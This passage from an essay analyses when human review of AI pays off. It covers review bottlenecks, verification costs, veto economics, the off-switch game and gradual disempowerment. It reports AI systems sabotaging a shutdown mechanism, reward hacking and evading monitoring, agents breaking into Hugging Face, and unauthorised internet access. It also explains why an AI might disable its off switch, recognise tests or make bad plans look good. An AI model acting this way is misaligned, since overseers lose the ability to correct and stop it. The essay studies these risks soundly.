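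Experts' preferences were the standard here, and the experts didn't agree much. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion and without filtering, a researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% comes from keeping only the pairs with a large gap in scores. The models did not have a discussion like the researchers', and in an exchange of comments on *TASTE*, one of its developers conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked it over.

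The models also tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question as worded, though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, but its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample of 18 is very small, but a firm that asks an AI to compare plans for Spain may get the plan that best fits the brief, even if the brief is wrong.

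Newer models don't seem to be closing the gap. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that scores on a version of the test without a shortcut have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and that some are now below chance. Choosing at random would score about 50%, so a model that reliably scores lower tends to make the opposite choice from the experts. Mowshowitz suggests that this may simply reflect different philosophies of research.

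Nobody knows whose proposals would have worked. Finding out would require funding a good number from both the experts and the AI and waiting for the results. The clothing chain has the same difficulty with its four decisions a year. Until then, a low score on such a test is a weak reason to trust either the experts or the AI over the other.

### Who writes the shortlist

Even a board that is free to choose can choose only among the options it sees. An AI that drafts those options can therefore gain real authority over the decision, even though the directors formally approve it.

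Suppose there are ten countries the chain could enter, and the AI puts three in front of the board. The directors always pick the one they prefer. If the AI's ranking matches theirs, they get their first choice. If its ranking is unrelated to theirs, they have only a 30% chance of seeing their first choice, and on average they get something between their second and third. If its ranking is the exact reverse of theirs, they see their three least favourite countries and choose their eighth favourite. The minutes would look the same in each case, with three options, a discussion and a vote.

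Park's work on the values that vendors build into their models is a reason to take the mismatch seriously. In a second experiment, Park had models rank a company's stakeholders by importance. The vendor's training changed which groups ranked highest but did not make the rankings neutral, so a firm that buys the model also gets a view on whose interests come first. If the clothing chain's owners disagree about growth and dividends, the model's default could decide the question before they discuss it.

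Strong defaults are also hard to shift. Park measures how far a model's recommendations must move from their usual pattern before it recommends the other option more often. The distance is 0.51 if the model normally recommends one option 90% of the time, but 1.61 if it does so 99% of the time. A firm could therefore need about three times as much room for change to reverse the stronger default. The vendor's training may not leave that much room, and better prompts can't create more.

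A company can drift into this position without taking a view on the disputed question of whether people should hand such power to AI. Directors are short of time, and they want their staff to give them a well-written list of three options with the trade-offs of each.

Adding one independent option can improve the board's choice considerably. In the worst case above, the AI's list contains only the board's eighth, ninth and tenth choices. If someone adds one of the other seven countries at random, the board will prefer it to anything on the AI's list, and on average it will be the board's fourth choice. A considered option should do better than a random one. But it has to be good enough to compete with the AI's options, so the firm needs people who still know how to develop one, and they need to do it before they read the AI's list.

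## Does human review hold back output and growth?

Developing an independent option takes people's time, as does every other kind of oversight. AI can now produce far more work in an hour than a person can check in a day. Suppose a share h of a job stays at human speed and the rest becomes s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

**1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)**

If the human part of a job takes 5% of the original time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole job gets about 17 times faster. The speed-up can never exceed 20 times, however fast the AI becomes, because the human part still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

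Even a small part of a process can limit the overall gain in speed if it stays slow. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a rewritten tool for generating synthetic genetic data. Its main computing step ran 98.6 times faster than the old tool's, but the full process ran only 59.6 times faster. Steps that took up 0.7% of the original running time would explain the whole difference if they didn't speed up at all.

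Suppose a software team used to spend eight hours writing a change and two hours reviewing it. If AI writes the code 100 times faster, the change takes 2.08 hours instead of ten, which is 4.8 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster would save only about four minutes, while halving the review time would save an hour. But AI-written code may be harder to follow than a colleague's. If the review takes four hours instead of two, the whole process is only about 2.5 times as fast as before.

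Changes also have to wait for review. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and review times vary, a team that can review ten changes a day takes an average of 1/(10 − daily arrivals) days to get each one through. That is half a day if eight arrive daily and ten days if 9.9 do, so AI that raises the team's output of code by less than a quarter can make the delay 20 times longer. Once more than ten arrive daily, the backlog grows until the team writes less code or reviews it less carefully.

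The formula for the net value of a review left out most of this loss. Suppose a job runs about 105 times faster than before without a reviewer, but 10% of the results are wrong. Adding a reviewer who fixes every error takes 5% of the original time and reduces the speedup to 17 times. The firm does better without the reviewer unless each wrong result costs it more than about seven times what a correct one earns. This assumes the firm can use six times as much work, and a clothing chain that needs one new checkout page gains little from having six.

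### How much AI companies still rely on people

AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than anyone else, and they publish some figures on it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. One complex code migration went six times faster than it would have a year earlier. By the formula, at most a sixth of that job can have stayed at its old speed.

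Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

The 88% is a share of changes, not of working time. If the person's part of each of those changes takes as long as the whole change used to, coding can become at most 1.14 times as fast. If it takes a tenth as long, the limit is about 11 times. So the figure doesn't show that people are holding Google back. Faster coding may also do little for research if experiments have to wait for computing power. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of the company's models (Mathur,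 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless things changed quickly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

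If the successful tasks took no human time and the rest took as long as ever, a 46% success rate would speed up this work by a factor of 1.85. But someone has to check which tasks succeeded, and if checking each task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the factor falls to about 1.56. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

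Anthropic seems to have sped up more. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that research work done by AI probably explained most of the gain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would show how much human review matters.

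According to *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, an automated news summary from PulseAugur, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per quarter by May. If they spend as many hours reviewing code as before, each line gets an eighth of the review time. None of these companies' figures shows how long code waits for a reviewer or how much code they release unread.

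### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource is no longer intelligence but people's capacity to check what AI produces. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

**wage × time until the result is known / reviewer's experience**

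The time it takes to discover a mistake can range from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a bad investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often judge how something will turn out without waiting. A firm uses AI for a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and checks the result if checking costs less than the firm's budget for it. These two tests divide work into four zones, shown here with examples for a clothing chain.

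| | Cheap to automate | Expensive to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Affordable to check** | Safe industrial zone: resizing product photos | Human artisan zone: altering a coat to fit |
| **Too expensive to check** | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year demand forecast for Spain | Pure tacit zone: spotting the designer who will matter in ten years |

Suppose AI can cheaply do half of all tasks, and people can afford to check 40% of the tasks AI can do and 40% of those it can't. AI then does 20% of all tasks with a check and 30% without one. If computing power doubles, AI in the model can do every task, 40% with a check and 60% without. If reviewers' experience then halves, and waiting times are evenly spread across tasks, the checked share falls to 20% and the unchecked share rises to 80%. Better AI alone increases both checked and unchecked work, and checked work shrinks only when reviewers get worse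 or more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues use "measurability gap" for the difference between what AI can do and what people have the capacity to check. In the example, the gap starts at 10 percentage points, but 30% of tasks go unchecked. The gap is smaller because some of the reviewers' capacity covers tasks that AI can't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the amount of unchecked work, rather than the gap, as the source of risk.

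The cost to verify is a slightly odd measure because it reflects the cost of carrying risk more than the cost of checking work. A board can read a forecast for Spain in an afternoon, but the formula includes all ten years until the result is known. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that whoever signs off stays liable for the whole period. A firm might therefore reduce the risk more cheaply by opening three trial shops than by hiring better reviewers.

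In the model, AI can eventually do every task cheaply if computing power grows without limit, and the share of tasks that AI does and people check can't exceed the share people can afford to check. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. The model takes wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, so its prediction that the gap will widen depends on the assumption that computing power will outgrow human experience.

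The most important assumption is that unchecked AI work adds nothing to productive capacity. Suppose AI does 1,000 units of work and people check 400 of them. If an unchecked unit is worth nothing, output is 400, and only more checking can raise it. If an unchecked unit is worth 0.9 of a checked one on average, output is 940, and review adds little. If each unchecked unit destroys as much value as a checked one creates, output is −200. Zero is clearly too low a value for some unchecked work, since an AI that prices 98% of coats correctly earns money whether or not anyone checks the prices. It may be too high for other work, such as a forecast that leads a retail chain to expand into the wrong country.

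### When skipping the check pays

A firm can profit from skipping human review while harming others. Suppose an AI agent's job has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 20,000, and a review that costs 80 would prevent it. The expected loss is 200, so the review is worthwhile overall. But if the firm would bear only 5,000 of the loss and its customers the rest, the firm's expected loss is 50. On average, skipping the review saves the firm 30 and costs its customers 150.

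Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks fine at first, such as software that passes every test but contains a hidden security weakness. They calculate the harm as the amount of AI work, times the share nobody checks, times the degree of misalignment. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it unchecked, and misalignment of 10%, the harm is 60 units. In their model, this harm drains the economy's capital, while measured output can keep rising until the hidden faults cause a failure.

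### Fewer juniors, and experts who train the AI

They also argue that people's capacity to check will decline, because experts learn by doing routine work first and AI is taking over that work. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows each year with the time people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and shrinks by a fixed fraction as knowledge goes out of date or people retire.

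Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience then settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5. If AI cuts routine work to a tenth of their time, their experience eventually falls to 1, but it is still about 3.4 after five years and 2.5 after ten. A firm that stops hiring juniors may therefore notice nothing wrong for years, and may need just as long to rebuild the lost experience. In the model, the firm can avoid the decline by having people spend the freed time on realistic simulations, but it then has to pay for practice that people used to get from the work itself.

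Catalini and colleagues also attribute the decline to a "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI's mistake, the correction becomes training data, which makes that expert less necessary for the next AI. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge. Firms could use these corrections to obtain the private information that keeps a human reviewer useful in Amin and colleagues' model. But a good record of past mistakes also makes checking faster, as Catalini and colleagues accept, so the overall effect could be to strengthen or weaken oversight.

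Employment data fit the first step of the argument about juniors. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) mentions a Stanford analysis in which employment among younger software developers fell 20% from its peak in late 2022. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of the fall among developers. The second step, that a shortage of juniors now will mean worse reviewers in the 2030s, is untested. The nearest evidence is the colonoscopy studies, which have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill.

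### When human work is the weak link

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) finds that output is lower when AI can only advise people than when it can also work autonomously. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. Autonomous AI can do either job. It mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, so a government might still prefer advisory AI for the sake of fairness.

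The result on output is unsurprising, because autonomous AI can do everything that advisory AI can and more. In models of this type, an unsolved problem produces nothing but causes no damage. A person in these models can therefore add value by contributing knowledge, but not by preventing harm such as an AI deleting a database.

Other models treat human work as essential to production. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, one failed step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argues from this model that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

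Suppose a product needs five steps, one of them done by a human, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Raising the human step to 99% would increase the chance of a good product by 5.9 percentage points. If AI first raised the other four steps to 99%, the same improvement would add 8.6 points.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that review loses value as AI improves, because that finding concerned people who correct the AI's mistakes, not people who carry out an essential step of their own. As AI improves, a manager who negotiates the lease in Spain becomes more valuable, while one who proofreads the AI's draft lease becomes less so.

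The O-ring model also suggests that automation happens in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) credits Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb with showing that this happens because workers reallocate their time. A worker who hands one task to AI can do the remaining tasks more carefully, so AI has to be even better to replace the worker at those. In the paper's own model, the gains come from joining neighbouring steps into one block of AI work, and appear only once the AI is good enough for longer blocks.

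Review costs can produce such a threshold. Suppose a firm can check each of three steps for 10 per check, or check once at the end for 10. An error costs nothing to fix if someone catches it at its own step, but 100 if it is found at the end. Checking every step costs 30. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, a single final check costs 37 on average, including the cost of fixing errors, so the firm checks every step, as it would at 80%. At 95%, the average cost of a single final check falls to 24, and the firm checks only at the end.

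The effect of a weak link on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, slow improvement in people's work holds back growth if the elasticity is below one.

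The speed-up formula matches a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of one half between human work and everything else. If human work is 5% of the total and everything else becomes 100 times more productive, output rises 17-fold, and further productivity gains in everything else can't raise it more than 20-fold in total. With an elasticity of one, output rises about 79-fold and has no upper limit. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, uses a single constant for how well human and AI work combine, but its developers warn that the real relationship is likely to be much more complex and to change over time.

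The human share can also shrink. If it halves every year, the limit on the speed-up doubles every year, from 20 to 40 to 80. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's result is therefore about how long the weak links last, and it doesn't show that any particular review is one of them. Unlike sewing a coat, reading code is a step that a firm can skip and still have a product to ship.

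Experiments suggest that people still contribute more than delay to research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the main questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor data. The original authors knew that AI had written these versions and may have preferred their own approach.

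In a more objective test that measured results directly, agents working alone achieved at most 15% of the improvement that a new human-designed training method had produced, according to Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week study of 936 AI agents. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers, though the agents' papers scored higher for rigour. In all three studies, the agents mainly lacked judgement about what to try. A person has to supply that judgement early, because approving the finished paper wouldn't add it.

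### Will competition remove the reviewer?

If review slows a firm down, rivals that skip it may take its customers. Catalini and colleagues worry that reckless firms will outcompete careful ones in this way. Competition should remove reviews that cost more than they save, but it could also remove worthwhile ones, because the rare losses they prevent take a long time to show up.

Suppose 100 firms skip human review, and each has a 2% chance per year of a failure that ruins it. After ten years, about 82 of them would still be in business, and they would have had lower costs than rivals that kept review. A firm that kept review could easily go bankrupt before its rivals' failures showed that review was worthwhile, and investors who compared profits over three years would have mistakenly backed the firms that skipped it.

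The pressure to skip review is weaker when other things also slow firms down. When review was the only slow step, skipping it made the job six times faster. If another 10% of the work also has to stay at its old speed, for example because experiments have to wait for computers or customers need time to decide, skipping review makes the job only 46% faster. Google's figures fit this, since it keeps people involved in most code changes and, according to Mathur, its recent models still compete with the best. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said in the same interview that Google would keep human oversight of AI's self-improvement, out of concern about losing control. Google also expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects this year, so its example may not apply to smaller companies.

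Liability can give firms a reason to pay for review. In the example with an expected loss of 200, a firm that had to pay for all the harm would spend 80 on review. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns. A firm with only 5,000 would still skip the review, even if it were liable for 20,000. Liability is therefore least effective for small firms running powerful agents.

Compulsory insurance would help with that. An insurer covering the full 20,000 must charge at least 200 for an unreviewed job but could charge far less for a reviewed one, so even a firm with few assets would save money by paying for the review. The insurer must be able to estimate the risk and confirm that the review took place. Catalini and colleagues therefore call for standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. They predict that firms able to guarantee AI's results, and to pay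 when it fails, will earn much of the profit as the work becomes cheap. But insurers will have few past losses on which to base prices when the AI changes every few months.

Customer trust is probably the weakest of these forces. Some customers may pay extra for human review, but they can't see whether the reviewer read anything. A firm whose reviewer approves 300 proposals a day can make the same promise as one whose reviewer checks ten.

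A serious incident can lead a firm to add human effort without any of this. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January. The growth sped up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That faster growth came after the harm was done, at a company that could afford the extra work.

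## What is oversight worth when the AI's aims may differ from ours?

In most of the cases so far, the AI was doing the job its owner wanted but got some of it wrong. A misaligned AI can be very good at pursuing its aims and still harm its owner.

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether an AI's aims match ours. Suppose a clothing chain wants profit but its software pursues sales volume. In 999 decisions out of 1,000, the same choice serves both aims and earns 10. In the remaining one, the software signs a clearance deal that sells a whole season's stock below cost and loses 50,000. The software is right 99.9% of the time, yet it loses the chain about 40 per decision on average. A test of 300 decisions would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. A longer test would help only if later decisions resemble the tested ones, which they won't if the AI behaves differently when it can tell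 it is being tested.

### The price of a veto

Oversight then works like insurance. Suppose an AI proposes a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Letting it act unchecked yields 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If an overseer can veto the plan but makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the average is

**0.9·10·(1 − e) − 0.1·50·e = 9 − 14e**

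A perfect veto yields 9. A veto that is wrong 30% of the time yields 4.8, and one that is wrong 40% of the time yields 3.4, which is worse than no veto. The veto helps only if it is wrong less than about 36% of the time.

At a 30% error rate, the overseer loses the firm an average of 2.7 per plan by stopping good plans and saves it 3.5 by stopping bad ones. The 2.7 is like an insurance premium. In a run of five plans, there is a 59% chance that all five are good, in which case the overseer can only lose the firm money. A board that judged the overseer on those five plans would probably remove it.

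A larger possible loss makes a poor veto more attractive at first. The table varies only the size of the loss, with the probabilities fixed. It also includes the option of not running the AI, which yields 0.

| Loss from a bad plan | AI unchecked | Veto wrong 30% of the time | Veto wrong 40% of the time | Veto is the best option if wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 36% |
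| 90 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 200 | −11 | 0.3 | −2.6 | 31% |
| 1,000 | −91 | −23.7 | −34.6 | 8% |

Up to a possible loss of 90, the firm's alternative to giving an overseer a veto is to run the AI unchecked. That alternative gets worse as the possible loss grows, so the firm can accept a less accurate overseer. Beyond 90, the alternative is to leave the AI switched off, and the larger the possible loss, the more accurate the overseer has to be to justify running it. At a possible loss of 1,000, an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time is far better than no overseer, but the firm still shouldn't run the AI. Having a human in the loop is therefore a weak argument for using an AI that could do enormous damage.

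### Would the AI let a person stop it?

All of this assumes that the AI waits for the veto. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an AI would have a reason to wait. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

In the game, the AI moves first and has three options. It can carry out a plan without consulting the person. It can announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The plan is worth U to the person. The person's choices follow U at least roughly, but the person can't write down all the preferences behind it, so the AI is unsure what U is. By assumption, the AI's only goal is to make U as large as possible.

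The AI's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

**Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)**

Here E is an average over the AI's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U. In the example with a loss of 50, Δ is 5 with a perfect overseer, 0.8 with one who is wrong 30% of the time, and −0.6 with one who is wrong 40% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the AI's expected gain from waiting for that decision, Δ, is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the AI thinks its plan could be either good or bad, because the person would stop a bad plan and prevent a loss that the AI also wants to avoid. If the AI is certain of the plan's value, U, it learns nothing from the person's decision, and waiting is optimal only if the person never errs.

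For a person who does err, they assume that the AI's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive becomes

**Δ = σ²·r − |μ|·c**

where r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the AI is less certain and the person's decisions track the plan's value more closely. At the other extreme, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

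They also assume that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. In their model, someone who wrongly stops 27% of the plans worth +10 would let through fewer than 1% of those worth −50, and the veto in the example would yield about 6.5. This assumption is probably too generous, since testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval requests let through most of the clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

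A designer can't solve the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI that unsure can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra deference also reduced the AI's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for general-purpose agents.

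The result also assumes that the person is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and even an AI helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes do best to avoid shutdown. The AI's incentive to defer also depends on how reliable it thinks the overseer is. If the overseer is wrong 30% of the time but the AI puts the figure at 40%, a well-meaning AI will bypass a veto that was worth having.

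The largest gap is the assumption that the AI wants what the person wants. If an AI values a plan at +10 regardless of how the plan affects the firm, it loses that value by being stopped and gains nothing. Being unsure what people want gives an AI a reason to accept being stopped only if it is trying to do what they want.

### When obedience is worth its cost

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers an AI that receives a series of orders and can disobey them. The AI shares the person's interests but has to infer them from the orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order.

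Software that has seen a manager's past orders might infer how the manager weighs profit against unsold stock. If the manager then orders a 3% markdown on a coat that should plainly get 30%, the software could apply the 30%. Milli and colleagues prove that an AI that makes the best use of past orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person is ever wrong. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that really are best. When the person is more careless, disobedience can help more, but the AI takes longer to learn what the person wants.

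The proof requires the AI to have the right model of what people might care about. Suppose the manager refuses deep discounts because they damage the brand. If the software's model includes only profit and stock, it will treat every refusal as a mistake. In simulations, an AI whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. An AI whose model included irrelevant considerations was more obedient than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

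Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving the AI a model that is too complex rather than too simple, and having it obey for a trial period while it checks whether the model can explain each order taken alone. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the AI should keep obeying. They conclude that AI should eventually decide for itself when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their tests used simulated people, and real managers' mistakes are likely to be less regular.

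The case for obedience is stronger if the AI may not share the firm's interests at all. In the example with a loss of 50, an overseer who is wrong 40% of the time costs the firm 0.6 per plan. Suppose that figure applies to an aligned AI, and that every plan from a misaligned AI would lose 50. The same overseer would stop 60% of the misaligned AI's plans, saving the firm an average of 30 per proposed plan. The veto is then worth having if the chance of misalignment is more than about 2%.

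But a misaligned AI might be good at making its plans look attractive. If the overseer stopped only 2% of those plans, the veto would be worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment exceeded about 38%. The veto protects against a misaligned AI only if the overseer can judge the plan by something other than the AI's own account of it.

### Evidence about what AI systems pursue

We can't be sure what a trained AI is optimising, because its developer can't specify a reward that covers every situation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to the incomplete contract between an employer and a worker, which can't cover every situation either. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then also suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do. They also cite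 a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

Ordinary faults in training may have similar effects. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including some where a model could earn its reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed such cheating. In simulations, that model tried to evade safety monitoring and alter its own reward. It had shown no comparable behaviour before the extra training.

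Two incidents in 2026 took place outside simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the real internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, ITmedia reports.

Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, found in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so they aren't clear evidence of bad aims. They do show that an average reveals little about the worst cases.

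Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence in the Hugging Face case that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. That seems right for a firm's decision about oversight, which doesn't depend on whether the agents had volition. The firm needs to know how likely the behaviour is to recur and whether anyone could stop it in time.

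In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new estimate on several claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

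*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They called their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

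If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, we can count on it staying low only while those limits last. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's models are approaching them faster than before. In the veto example, a more capable AI could cause a larger loss and may also be harder to judge. Both are reasons to leave the AI switched off for the riskiest jobs.

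### When the overseer has the wrong aims

The overseer's aims can also differ from the principal's. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so that lying earned them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had an AI report the rolls and gave it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in six were honest. People who had to write explicit rules for the AI cheated much less than those who set a goal, perhaps because writing a rule for lying is harder to excuse than asking for profit.

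Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were considerably more likely than human agents to comply with instructions to cheat fully. Newer models may refuse more often.

The experiments were online and the stakes were small, but the finding casts doubt on the theory of obedience's assumption that the person giving orders always wants the right thing. A sales manager who tells an AI to hit the quarterly target, and doesn't ask how, is exercising oversight "over the loop". If the AI then misleads customers, it has followed the manager's wishes and harmed the owners. Human staff might have refused or complained, and replacing them with an obedient AI removes that check. An owner may therefore want an AI that always lets a manager stop it but can refuse some of the manager's orders.

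### Losing control one handover at a time

A firm could also lose the ability to stop its AI through a series of decisions that each look worthwhile. Suppose a chain has 20 departments, and each would save 1 million a year by handing its decisions to AI. As long as enough experienced staff remain, the chain could go back to running itself if the AI went badly wrong. Suppose that ability is worth 40 million a year, and one of the handovers will destroy it, but nobody knows which. If each handover is equally likely to be the one, even the first has an expected cost of 2 million a year, twice what it saves. Every department's accounts would still show a saving, because no department's budget includes the value of the fallback.

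In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about society as a whole. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need human work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does most of the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

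Competitive pressure to reduce oversight could cause people to lose influence even if no AI seeks power. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. For example, firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but steer less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. They argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent either.

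Hadfield and Koh describe a formal model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that markets alone may not protect people, but the result depends on the assumption that buyers can't tell the machines apart perfectly.

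*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. The criticism is reasonable, since AI development depends on power grids, chip factories and stable government, which a society with decaying institutions might not be able to maintain. But such a breakdown would mostly replace one danger with another, because it could be as bad as a loss of control.

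Another reply is that people would still own the companies, and AI that shares their aims could warn them. This is the strongest objection if alignment works well, though people who own little would benefit less. Handovers may also be easier to reverse than the argument assumes. At Amazon, a product manager suspended a warehouse system within minutes of a complaint. That was possible because managers still knew how to assign staff themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to fade as firms stop investing in human skills.

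The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how far it has gone or found the point at which it becomes irreversible. A modest step for a firm is to have someone outside the department making the handover assess the harm from losing the fallback, because that department won't.

### Authority for its own sake

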